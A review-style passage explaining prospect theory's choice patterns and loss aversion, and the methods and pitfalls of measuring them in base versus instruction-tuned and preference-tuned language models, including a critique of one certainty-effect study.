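# Loss aversion and prospect-theory choice patterns in base, instruction-tuned and RLHF language models

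## The choice patterns and the stages of training

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, after finding that people's choices between simple gambles systematically violate the standard economic theory of the time. People give too much weight to certain outcomes and more weight to a loss than to an equal gain. They will also gamble to avoid a loss but refuse a similar gamble over a gain. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same questions about gambles. Developers first train these models to predict text, most of it written by people, and then tune them to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that people prefer. The question here is whether this tuning makes a model's choices between gambles more like people's.

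A model that has only learned to predict human writing may already reproduce human choices, since the writing is full of them. Tuning might then strengthen these patterns or replace them with correct arithmetic. Telling these possibilities apart requires defining exactly what each choice pattern is and what each stage of training does to a model.

### Certainty, gains and losses

The baseline for all the patterns is expected value, the sum of the outcomes after each is multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected value of 3,200, so someone who cared only about the average result would take it over a sure 3,000. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave that choice to 95 people, along with variants that changed the probabilities or turned the gains into losses.

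| The choice | Took the 4,000 option | Took the 3,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| Win 4,000 at 80%, or win 3,000 for sure | 20% | 80% |
| Win 4,000 at 20%, or win 3,000 at 25% | 65% | 35% |
| Lose 4,000 at 80%, or lose 3,000 for sure | 92% | 8% |
| Lose 4,000 at 20%, or lose 3,000 at 25% | 42% | 58% |

Expected utility theory, the account that Kahneman and Tversky were attacking, allows a preference for the sure 3,000 because a person can value money at a diminishing rate, so that 3,000 is worth more than 80% as much as 4,000. The second row differs from the first only in that both probabilities are a quarter as large. If u(x) is the value a person puts on a sum x, taking the sure 3,000 in the first choice means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Taking the 4,000 gamble in the second means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), so u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000). No single way of valuing money satisfies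 both, yet the majority took the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 4,000 gamble in the second.

This is the certainty effect, a shift towards an option when its outcome becomes certain, beyond what the change in probability warrants. Showing it takes two problems, because a person or model that picks the sure 3,000 in the first and the 3,000 gamble in the second is cautious but consistent. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found the same shift with small sums that one participant in ten actually played for. Of 77 people, 78% chose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45. In another group, only 42% chose a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $45.

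The third row of the table reverses the first. People who had avoided the gamble over gains now chose it by 92% to 8%, although its expected loss of 3,200 is worse than the sure loss of 3,000. This tendency to avoid risk over gains but seek it over equivalent losses is called the reflection effect. It can leave people with a worse combination of bets. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Most people therefore ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another group of 86 people saw the two combinations side by side, all of them chose the better one.

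People avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses when probabilities are moderate or high, but they do the reverse when probabilities are low. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts, to find the amount at which each student would switch. The median student valued a 95% chance of $100 at $78, below its expected value of $95, and a 5% chance of $100 at $14, above its expected value of $5. Risk attitudes were reversed for losses. A 95% chance of losing $100 was only as bad as a sure loss of $84, while a 5% chance of losing it was as bad as a sure loss of $8. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole fourfold pattern. A language model that takes a small chance of a large gain over a sure amount equal to its expected value is therefore choosing as people do, and any test of risk attitudes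 has to separate low probabilities from moderate and high ones.

The reflection effect is easy to confuse with the framing effect, a change of choice when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. The standard example is the "Asian disease" problem from the 1981 paper, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One group of 152 people chose between a programme that saves 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% took the first. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die; under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of this group took the first.

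In the reflection problems the outcomes change. Winning 3,000 and losing 3,000 leave a person in different positions, and no one is obliged to treat them alike. In the disease problem only the wording changes, because 200 saved and 400 dead describe the same result. A chooser who recognizes this and gives the same answer to both versions is immune to framing, but can still show the reflection effect on every pair of gambles. Since a language model encounters the problem only through its wording, reflection and framing need separate tests.

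### Loss aversion

A person can accept or decline a coin toss that wins an amount G on heads and loses an amount L on tails. If G and L are equal, the toss has an expected value of zero, the same as declining, but most people decline. Loss aversion, written λ (lambda), is how many times as much a loss weighs as an equal gain, so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. In the simplest model, a person accepts the toss only when G is greater than λ × L.

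In the 1992 study, graduate students said how large a possible win would have to be for them to risk a given loss. The median answer was $61 for a possible loss of $25, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150. The ratio of win to loss is therefore about two, slightly higher for the smallest bet and slightly lower for the largest. Later work has found roughly the same figure. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

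Turning down a favourable coin toss does not prove loss aversion, because risk aversion would produce the same refusal. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with an equal or higher expected value, and it does not require a possible loss. The people who took the sure 3,000 were risk averse in a problem where nobody could lose anything. To separate the two, Tversky and Kahneman gave the students a coin toss between losing $20 and winning $50, and asked what prize would make a toss with a possible loss of $50 equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so the students wanted to win $62 more in return for risking a loss that was $30 larger. The experimenters then added $70 to each of the three fixed amounts, so that neither toss could lose money. The worse outcome was again $30 lower, but this time the students wanted only $29 more in return. If general risk aversion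 had caused the demand for double compensation, that demand should have persisted after the $70 was added.

Problems that contain only losses cannot measure the loss-aversion coefficient λ. In a choice between an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a sure loss of 3,000, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. A model that chooses the gamble is showing risk seeking over losses. Measuring its loss aversion requires problems that set gains against losses.

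### The formulas

Prospect theory replaces expected value with two functions. The value function v converts a gain or loss x, counted from where the person stands now, into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses

The probability weighting function w converts a stated probability p into the weight that it carries in the decision:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

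A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is then worth w(p) × v(x). When α, λ and γ all equal 1, the formulas reduce to expected value, which makes them a convenient way to measure how far any chooser departs from it. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted functions of this form to language models' answers.

An α below 1 means that each further unit of money gained or lost counts for less, which favours caution when choosing between gains and gambling when choosing between losses. A γ below 1 gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters for each of their 25 students and reported medians of α = 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

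With these numbers, we can work through the certainty problem. Only the ratio of the two prizes matters, so we can set the value of 3,000 to 1. The value of 4,000 is then (4/3)^0.88, or about 1.29. An 80% chance has a weight of w(0.8) ≈ 0.61, so the gamble is worth 0.61 × 1.29 ≈ 0.78. The sure 3,000 has a weight of 1 and is worth 1, so it is preferred. In the second problem, w(0.2) ≈ 0.26 and w(0.25) ≈ 0.29. The 4,000 gamble is worth 0.26 × 1.29 ≈ 0.34 and the 3,000 gamble is worth 0.29, so the preference reverses, as it did for most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents.

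The weighting function accounts for almost all of this pattern. With the bent value curve alone and undistorted probabilities, the 4,000 gamble would have a slightly higher value in both problems, 1.03 to 1 in the first and 0.258 to 0.25 in the second. The first answer changes because the drop from certainty to 80% removes 39% of the option's weight, while the proportionally equal drop from 25% to 20% removes only about 10%. A language model could therefore show a strong certainty effect with no loss aversion, or the reverse, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

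The same arithmetic accounts for the losses. With a weighting parameter of 0.69, an 80% chance of losing 4,000 is about 0.86 times as bad as a sure loss of 3,000, so the gamble is the better choice. At the low probabilities, the larger loss scores 0.33 and the smaller 0.29, so the smaller loss is the better choice, consistent with the 58% who preferred it.

One caution in using these figures as the human standard is that λ equals the break-even ratio of a coin toss only if the value curve is straight and gains and losses carry equal weights. With all the 1992 medians in the formula, the gain G has to be about 2.7 times the loss L to break even, noticeably more than the doubling that the students asked for when asked directly. λ values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies fitted the same formula.

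People also don't show the reflection effect uniformly. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated most of the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the items, though the effects were usually weaker. The reflection effect was the least dependable pattern, appearing in 73% of the comparisons across problems and countries. The other patterns, including the certainty effect, appeared in every country. A model that shows the reflection effect inconsistently is therefore closer to people than the 92% in the table might suggest.

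The human evidence rests largely on hypothetical questions, so a language model's lack of money to lose is not enough reason to dismiss its answers. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee, and in their experience paying people according to their choices made little difference.

### From base model to chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any tuning to follow instructions. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every next word or fragment of a word, and training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit a very large body of text, mainly from the web. This training can have several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes stages that differ in their data and learning rate. A base model has no special disposition to answer questions. If it is given a choice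 between two gambles, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with a third gamble.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model further on instructions paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict text, but the text is now the replies a helpful assistant would give. If those replies include worked calculations of expected value or prudent advice about money, the model learns to produce more of them. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the examples can be uneven in quality and variety, and that subtle human preferences are hard to convey by example.

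Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons between a model's answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described the version that made the method famous. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, the base model, on examples. Next they trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which of several answers a human judge would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some developers have another AI model make the comparisons instead of people.

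Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use a reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The term "preference tuning" covers RLHF, DPO and other training on judgments of which answer is better. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label that marks a single answer as desirable or undesirable, according to *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages. The method's name is not evidence of how the resulting model chooses between gambles.

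Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. It rewards the model for correct answers rather than for answers people prefer. Of all the training stages, RLVR seems the most likely to improve arithmetic, which could bring the model's choices closer to maximizing expected value. Experiments are needed to show whether better arithmetic carries over to choices between gambles.

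Developers usually apply these methods in sequence, and the whole sequence is often called by the name of the last or best-known one. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "RLHF" has become a colloquial label for several overlapping approaches. The InstructGPT models of Ouyang and colleagues, the original "RLHF models", went through supervised fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning. The training sequence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows the recipe for the open model OLMo 2, with SFT, then DPO, then two rounds of RLVR. A paper that compares the finished OLMo 2 with its base and reports "the effect of RLHF" would be reporting the combined effect of four rounds of training, none of which is RLHF in the strict sense.

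Labels such as "aligned" need the same care. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, lists 21 released checkpoints (models saved at the end of a training stage) from seven lineages, each with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" version. In four of the seven, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the aligned version is a DPO release.

It can also be hard to tell which base model a tuned model came from. Tülu 3 comes from the Allen Institute, but its base is Meta's Llama 3.1. The developers of InternLM2 released two untuned models of the same size, one with additional pretraining, and trained the SFT version from the one without it. A matched pair is a base model and a tuned model known to have been trained from it. Unless two models are known to be matched, a difference in how they choose between gambles may have nothing to do with tuning. Even in a matched pair, the difference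 reflects everything done to the model between the two releases. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a researcher has to compare the preference-tuned checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint it started from.

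## How gamble choices are measured before and after tuning

Researchers can measure the effect of tuning by giving a base model and its tuned version the same gambles and comparing their choices. A tuned model will usually answer "Option A", but a base model may continue with another question instead of choosing. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested base and tuned models for the certainty effect, and in early trials the base models kept generating questions instead of answers. Researchers can get around this problem in several ways, but the method they choose can create a difference between the two models that has nothing to do with preferences.

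### Reading a choice from a model

The most direct method is to look for a choice in the text the model generates. This can work for a base model if the prompt breaks off where the choice should come. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used such prompts with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. They counted the first token (a word or part of a word) it generated as its choice if that token was "A" or "B". They allowed the base model 20 tokens and the tuned models 20,000, so the tuned models could work out expected values before choosing, while the base model had to answer at once.

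Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, because a single answer does not show how strong a preference is. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked each question ten times, while *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used 100 repetitions. For a model that chooses the gamble half the time, the measured rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten answers and 5 points with 100.

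Repeated sampling estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. With an open model, a researcher can read them directly. The model gives each possible next token i a score u, then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this formula is equivalent to a standard economic model of noisy choice, with the scores in place of utilities. Halving the temperature doubles the effect of every difference in score, which makes a model's choices more consistent without changing the scores. In greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most likely token, so it chooses a 51% option over a 49% option every time. A fair comparison therefore uses the same temperature for both models, which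 is not always possible. Marks and Vollberg requested 0.5 throughout, but two of their OpenAI models accept only 1.0.

Reading probabilities always produces an answer, even when the model was unlikely to give one. Suppose a base model gives 2% to "A", 3% to "B" and 95% to words that would start a new question. If we count only A and B, it prefers B by 60% to 40%, even though it would rarely give either answer. Buchanan and Foster check for this with a completeness index, the total probability of the listed options, which would be 0.05 here.

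Itzhak and colleagues read their base models from probabilities and applied a correction called DC-PMI (domain conditional pointwise mutual information). Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, devised it for multiple-choice questions. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not on the list. The rarer phrase can then lose to a wrong answer that is simply more common in text. DC-PMI compensates by dividing each answer's likelihood by its likelihood after a neutral prompt:

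score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

For the gambles, the neutral prompt was just "Answer:". Suppose a base model gives "Option A" a probability of 0.30 after the full question and 0.20 after "Answer:" alone, and gives "Option B" 0.50 in both cases. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so the corrected choice is A, although the model would have written B more often.

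A model's score can depend heavily on how its answers are read from its probabilities. On a question-answering test called OpenBookQA, Holtzman and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with raw probabilities and 58.0% with DC-PMI. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, DC-PMI lowered the score from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probability over the words of each answer raised it to 77.2%. Researchers can use accuracy to compare methods on these tests, but not on choices between gambles, which have no correct answer.

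"Option A" and "Option B" are about equally common phrases, so with gambles DC-PMI mainly removes a preference for one label. It can't remove a preference for whichever option comes last, because the neutral prompt contains no options. Itzhak and colleagues found that the base GPT-3 model picked the last option almost every time in a test about consumer products, even after they applied the correction.

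For the tuned models, they instead read choices from greedily decoded text. Of these, only Mistral-Instruct received a chat template, the formatting that separates user and model turns in a chatbot's training data. Its prompt also included an instruction to give only a choice, without explanation. The comparison with base Mistral therefore changed the reading method, template and instructions as well as the model. In a small check, applying DC-PMI to the tuned models gave similar results, so the correction probably does not explain the differences they found, but the template or the extra instruction could still have had an effect.

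Removing the template from the tuned model's prompts would make them identical to the base model's, but it would also test the tuned model under conditions it was not tuned for. It is better to test the tuned model with and without the template and see whether the difference from the base model remains.

### The bias score

Itzhak and colleagues measured the certainty effect with a bias score, the rate at which a model picks the target option in the bias-inducing condition minus its rate in the control condition. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, the target is the 3,000 option. People chose it 80% of the time when it was certain and 35% of the time when it had a 25% chance of paying out, so their score would be 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's choices shift in the same direction as people's.

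A score near zero is much harder to interpret, because very different choosers can produce it.

| How the chooser behaves | Takes 3,000 when certain | Takes 3,000 at 25% | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always maximizes expected value | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always takes the likelier prize | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the last option, with order balanced | 50% | 50% | 0 |
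| Chooses as people did in 1979 | 80% | 35% | 0.45 |
| Chooses as people did half the time, at random otherwise | 65% | 42.5% | 0.225 |

The choosers in the top two rows have consistent preferences, while the choices in the next two rows don't depend on the gambles. The choice rates distinguish these cases, so they are worth publishing along with the score. To distinguish random choice from always picking the last option, a researcher also has to separate the results by option order. A model that always picks the last option chooses the target whenever it comes last and never when it comes first.

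The bottom row is the most troublesome for a study of tuning. If tuning only stopped the model from answering at random half the time, the model's score would double from 0.225 to 0.45, and the certainty effect would appear to have strengthened when only the noise had changed. This is a realistic worry because base Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, at the start of the prompt.

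A claim about tuning also needs a statistical test of the difference between the base and tuned models' scores. The tuned model's score can be significantly above zero when the base model's is not, even if the two scores don't differ significantly from each other. Itzhak and colleagues tested the difference directly.

### Estimating loss aversion from mixed gambles

A mixed gamble has both a possible gain and a possible loss. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), the models chose between getting nothing and a coin toss that could win 40, 45 or 75. The possible loss ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the gain. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) would switch from accepting to rejecting when the loss reached half the gain, which is within that range.

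The simplest estimate of λ comes from the switching point, the loss at which a model goes from accepting a gamble to rejecting it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered models coin tosses with a fixed gain of $6 and various losses. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5, its λ is between 6/5 and 6/4, and they would record the midpoint, 1.35. This works well when a model switches once, but it gives little information about a model that accepts a loss of $3, rejects $4 and accepts $5.

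A logistic choice rule allows for such noise. In the simplest version, with a straight value curve and equal weights on the two outcomes, the value of the coin toss is

V = ½G − ½λL

and the probability of accepting it is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV))

Here β is choice sensitivity, or how reliably choices follow differences in value. The model accepts each gamble half the time when β is zero, but when β is large it accepts nearly every gamble with a positive V and rejects nearly every one with a negative V. The table gives the predicted acceptance rates for eight gambles under three combinations of λ and β.

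| λ | β | Loss L | G = 10 | G = 20 | G = 30 | G = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 10 | 48% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 20 | 43% | 45% | 48% | 50% |

Acceptance reaches 50% where G = λL. With λ = 2, that is a gain of 20 for a loss of 10, or 40 for a loss of 20. With λ = 1, the gain equals the loss. A fitting program searches for the λ and β whose predictions best match the observed answers. The position of the 50% line determines λ, and how steeply acceptance changes across it determines β. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses this line to estimate λ and finds values near 1 for the Qwen3 reasoning models.

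In the last two rows of the table, the 50% line is in the same place as in the first two, but acceptance ranges only from 43% to 55%. Ten answers per gamble would be too few to locate that line reliably, since each rate would have a standard error of about 16 points. If a base model answers almost at random, the program will still print a λ, but the data barely constrain it.

Very consistent choices also make λ hard to interpret. In a stock-trading task, Marks and Vollberg found that GPT-5-nano almost always chose the option with the higher expected value and never took a gamble whose gain equalled its loss. Any λ slightly above 1 would reproduce those refusals, so the fitted value of 1.106 (95% confidence interval 1.101 to 1.115) reflects how GPT-5-nano handled ties. The narrow interval is therefore not strong evidence of mild loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg did not interpret λ when the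 fitted choice model predicted at least 98% of the choices.

Some tests labelled "loss aversion" also measure other things. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) offers a choice between a sure gain and a coin toss that either loses the same amount or wins more than twice as much. A model that repeatedly takes the sure gain counts as loss averse, although ordinary risk aversion would lead to the same choice. The test also describes the coin toss as better on average, which is true only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. If the sure gain is 100 and the toss either wins 250 or loses 100, the toss has an expected value of 75, so a model that maximized expected value would take the sure gain and count as loss averse.

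### Why gambles with only losses cannot measure λ

Suppose option A loses x with probability p and option B loses y with probability q. Using the value and weighting functions from prospect theory,

V_A = −λ × w(p) × x^α

V_B = −λ × w(q) × y^α

The logistic rule depends on the difference between these values, multiplied by β:

β(V_A − V_B) = βλ × [w(q) × y^α − w(p) × x^α]

In loss-only problems, predicted choices depend on loss aversion (λ) and choice consistency (β) only through their product, βλ. A model with λ = 2 and β = 0.1 makes exactly the same predictions as one with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, so loss-only problems cannot distinguish strong loss aversion from reliable choice, however many are used.

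Adding problems with only gains appears to let the program separate λ from β, because those problems determine β alone. But no problem in the set requires the model to trade a gain against a loss, so the resulting λ measures whether the model's choices follow value more reliably over losses than over gains.

Ge and colleagues used gain and loss versions of three problems, with no mixed gambles. They recognized this difficulty and, in their main analysis, replaced λ and β with separate sensitivities for gains and losses. They still treat the ratio of the two as a stand-in for loss aversion, but their human data are evidence against doing so. For the 360 people they studied, the fitted sensitivity was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses. If the ratio measured loss aversion, these people would hardly care about losses. A better reading is that their choices over losses looked close to random under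 the fitted formula.

### Checking the fit

A fitted λ is meaningful only if the prospect-theory formula predicts the model's choices. Among the nine tuned models that Marks and Vollberg tested on abstract gambles, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest λ, 1.585, but also the worst fit. Prospect theory predicted its choices worse than a rule that assumed the same gambling rate for every problem. The model took the gamble on 32% of the trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and on 23% of those where it had the lower. It may just have been reluctant to gamble whatever the amounts, so its λ is poor evidence of loss aversion.

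A fit can have a small average error without constraining λ. If a model chooses each option about half the time on every problem, setting β to zero predicts its choice rates almost perfectly, whatever the value of λ. Ge and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the correlation between predicted and observed choice rates, which measures how well the formula captures changes in choices from one problem to the next.

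Two formulas that fit equally well can describe the same chooser very differently. When Ge and colleagues fitted the human answers with the standard version of prospect theory, the exponent of the value curve was 0.04 and the probability-weighting parameter was 0.13, implying extreme risk aversion and severe distortion of probabilities. When they used separate sensitivities for gains and losses, the same answers gave 0.87 and 0.79, close to what they found for most language models. In the standard version, several reasoning models also reached the upper limit of 1,000 on both λ and β. Comparing parameters before and after tuning is therefore meaningful only if the same formula fits both models' choices well and the estimates are not at the limits of the search.

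### Familiar problems, option order and missing answers

Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many textbooks, usually with an explanation of what most people choose and why it is inconsistent. A model that recognizes a problem may repeat either the human answer or the correction. Itzhak and colleagues varied the sums but kept both sums and probabilities close to the originals. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers to make recall less likely, for example by offering an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500. This prevents a model from reciting an answer word for word, but it may still recognize the structure of the problem.

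Descriptions of human choices can influence a model's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three meta-analyses, which estimated human λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then offered them coin tosses. The models were more loss averse when the abstract reported a higher λ. The prompt told them to use only the information provided, so the effect may partly reflect that instruction, and reading an abstract in a prompt is different from having seen it in training. Comparing matched base and tuned models does not remove the problem, because tuning may change how readily a model applies what it learned from the same textbooks.

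The order of the options also affects a model's choices. Ge and colleagues measured order consistency, which is 1 minus the average change in a model's choice rate when the options swap places. If a model takes a gamble 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its consistency on that problem is 0.6. Order strongly affected conversational models but had almost no effect on reasoning models. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option can change how strongly a model prefers it, but reverses the choice only when the two options are nearly equal in value. Estimates of λ are especially sensitive to order because they rely on these nearly equal gambles to locate the 50% line. If "accept" always comes first, a preference for first options will make a model look less loss averse than it is. Balancing the order prevents this but makes the choices look noisier.

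Tuned models sometimes decline to choose. GPT-4 did so often enough that Itzhak and colleagues reported its results from prompts that began with an example answer. Ge and colleagues excluded invalid answers from their choice rates. In one of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, GPT-4o picked neither option in 3.5% of cases. They counted these cases as halfway between the two options and got the same findings when they excluded them.

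With so few missing answers, how we treat them hardly matters, but with many it can determine the result. Suppose a tuned model refuses 40 of 100 problems and takes the safe option in 45 of the other 60. Its rate is 75% if we ignore the refusals. If it had answered every problem, the rate could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%. A base model never refuses when its choices are read from token probabilities, so the two models' rates may cover different sets of problems.

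### What a sound comparison needs

- A matched pair of models, with the same gambles, temperature and room for reasoning.
- The same method of reading choices from both models, with the tuned model tested with and without its chat template.
- Choice rates for each condition and each option order, as well as the bias score.
- Mixed gambles for estimating λ, reported together with β and a measure of fit.
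- Some gambles that do not resemble the textbook problems.
- A count of refusals and invalid answers, or the total probability on the listed options when the choice comes from token probabilities.
- A statistical test of the difference between the two models.

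## The certainty effect in base models and their tuned versions

Itzhak and colleagues were the first to report that tuning strengthens a prospect-theory pattern, in a paper released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. They tested base and tuned models from three families for the certainty effect, and the tuned models scored higher in all three. They concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF either introduce human-like biases or amplify existing ones. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores apply to a past generation. Showing that tuning caused the higher scores is also much harder than showing the difference itself.

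### The test

Itzhak and colleagues based their questions on the 1979 problems with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000. They wrote three templates, with variations such as giving the chances as probabilities or percentages, and filled them with prizes between $2,400 and $5,000. Using every order of the options, they produced 336 control questions, in which both prizes were uncertain, and 504 treatment questions, in which the smaller prize was certain. The smaller prize was the target option for the bias score.

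The prompts in the main test contained no sample answers, because a sample that favoured one kind of option could have pushed the model towards it. The researchers left out a few unclear answers from Flan-T5, a tuned model, which made up less than 5% of its total.

The base models were tested with corrected likelihoods and the tuned ones with greedy decoding. Both methods give the same answer every time, so each model in effect answered each question once. If the 840 questions were independent, a score's 95% margin of error would be at most about ±0.07. The real margin is wider because the questions are close variants of three templates.

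### The scores

| Model | Training, as the study classed it | Certainty score | Significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | Base | 0.00 | No |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | Yes |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | Yes |
| T5 | Base | 0.09 | Yes |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | No |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | Yes |

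The score of 0.67 for text-davinci-003 is the strongest evidence of the effect. Choice rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a difference of 0.67 means that the model took the smaller prize at least 67% of the time when it was certain and at most 33% of the time when it was not, which random answers could not produce. The lower scores are less informative because the published table gives only the difference between the two rates. A score of 0.24 could come from a model that almost always takes the smaller prize or from one that rarely does.

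Even a high score doesn't explain why a model switches. Both options in the control questions include a chance of $0, but in the treatment questions only the gamble does, because the other option is "$3000 with certainty". A model that avoided any option mentioning $0, and otherwise chose at random, would score 0.5 without weighing any probabilities, because it would take the smaller prize 100% of the time in the treatment questions and 50% in the control questions.

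The T5 scores in the table are for models with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Itzhak and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and found a lower certainty score. The larger, more capable tuned model therefore had the stronger bias, at least in this family.

They also compared the newer GPT-4 with text-davinci-003, using prompts that began with one unrelated sample question and answer. GPT-4 scored 0.20 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.43. OpenAI never released the base version of GPT-4, so this comparison can't show what tuning did to it. But OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too, and it scored less than half as high as the older model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF reliably produces a strong certainty effect.

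The score also depends on the prompt. In the same comparison, adding one unrelated example reduced text-davinci-003's score from 0.67 to 0.43. This drop of 0.24 is as large as the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002.

### How the scores compare with people's

The people who answered the 1979 problems scored 0.45 on the same scale, so text-davinci-003 had a stronger certainty effect than people did, while the other tuned models had a weaker one.

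The human score varies with the problem, though. Kahneman and Tversky also tested a version of the French economist Maurice Allais's puzzle. People chose between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing; 82% took the sure amount. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options left a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and only 17% chose the 2,400. The score for this pair is 0.65. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problems with prizes of $30 and $45, it was 0.36. These are the highest and lowest human scores across the three experiments. Text-davinci-003 scored about the same as the highest, and Mistral-Instruct scored a little below the lowest.

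The two kinds of score also measure different things, because the human percentages count people, who differ in how cautious they are, while the model percentages count questions, which differ in wording, prizes and option order. If a group of people scores 0.45, many of them could still be perfectly consistent. The same score for a model would mean that it is inconsistent under some wordings and prizes but not others.

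### Whether tuning caused the increase

Itzhak and colleagues based their claim about instruction tuning on the T5 and Mistral families. They argued that Flan-T5's training is well documented and that Mistral-Instruct had received only instruction tuning, so any difference from the base model must come from that step.

The T5 pair gives little support to the claim. Flan-T5 scored 0.08 higher than T5, but the researchers found the difference was not statistically significant. With this number of questions, the margin of error on a difference between two models' scores is up to about 0.10, even if the questions are treated as independent. T5 already had a small but significant certainty effect, and these data don't show whether tuning increased it.

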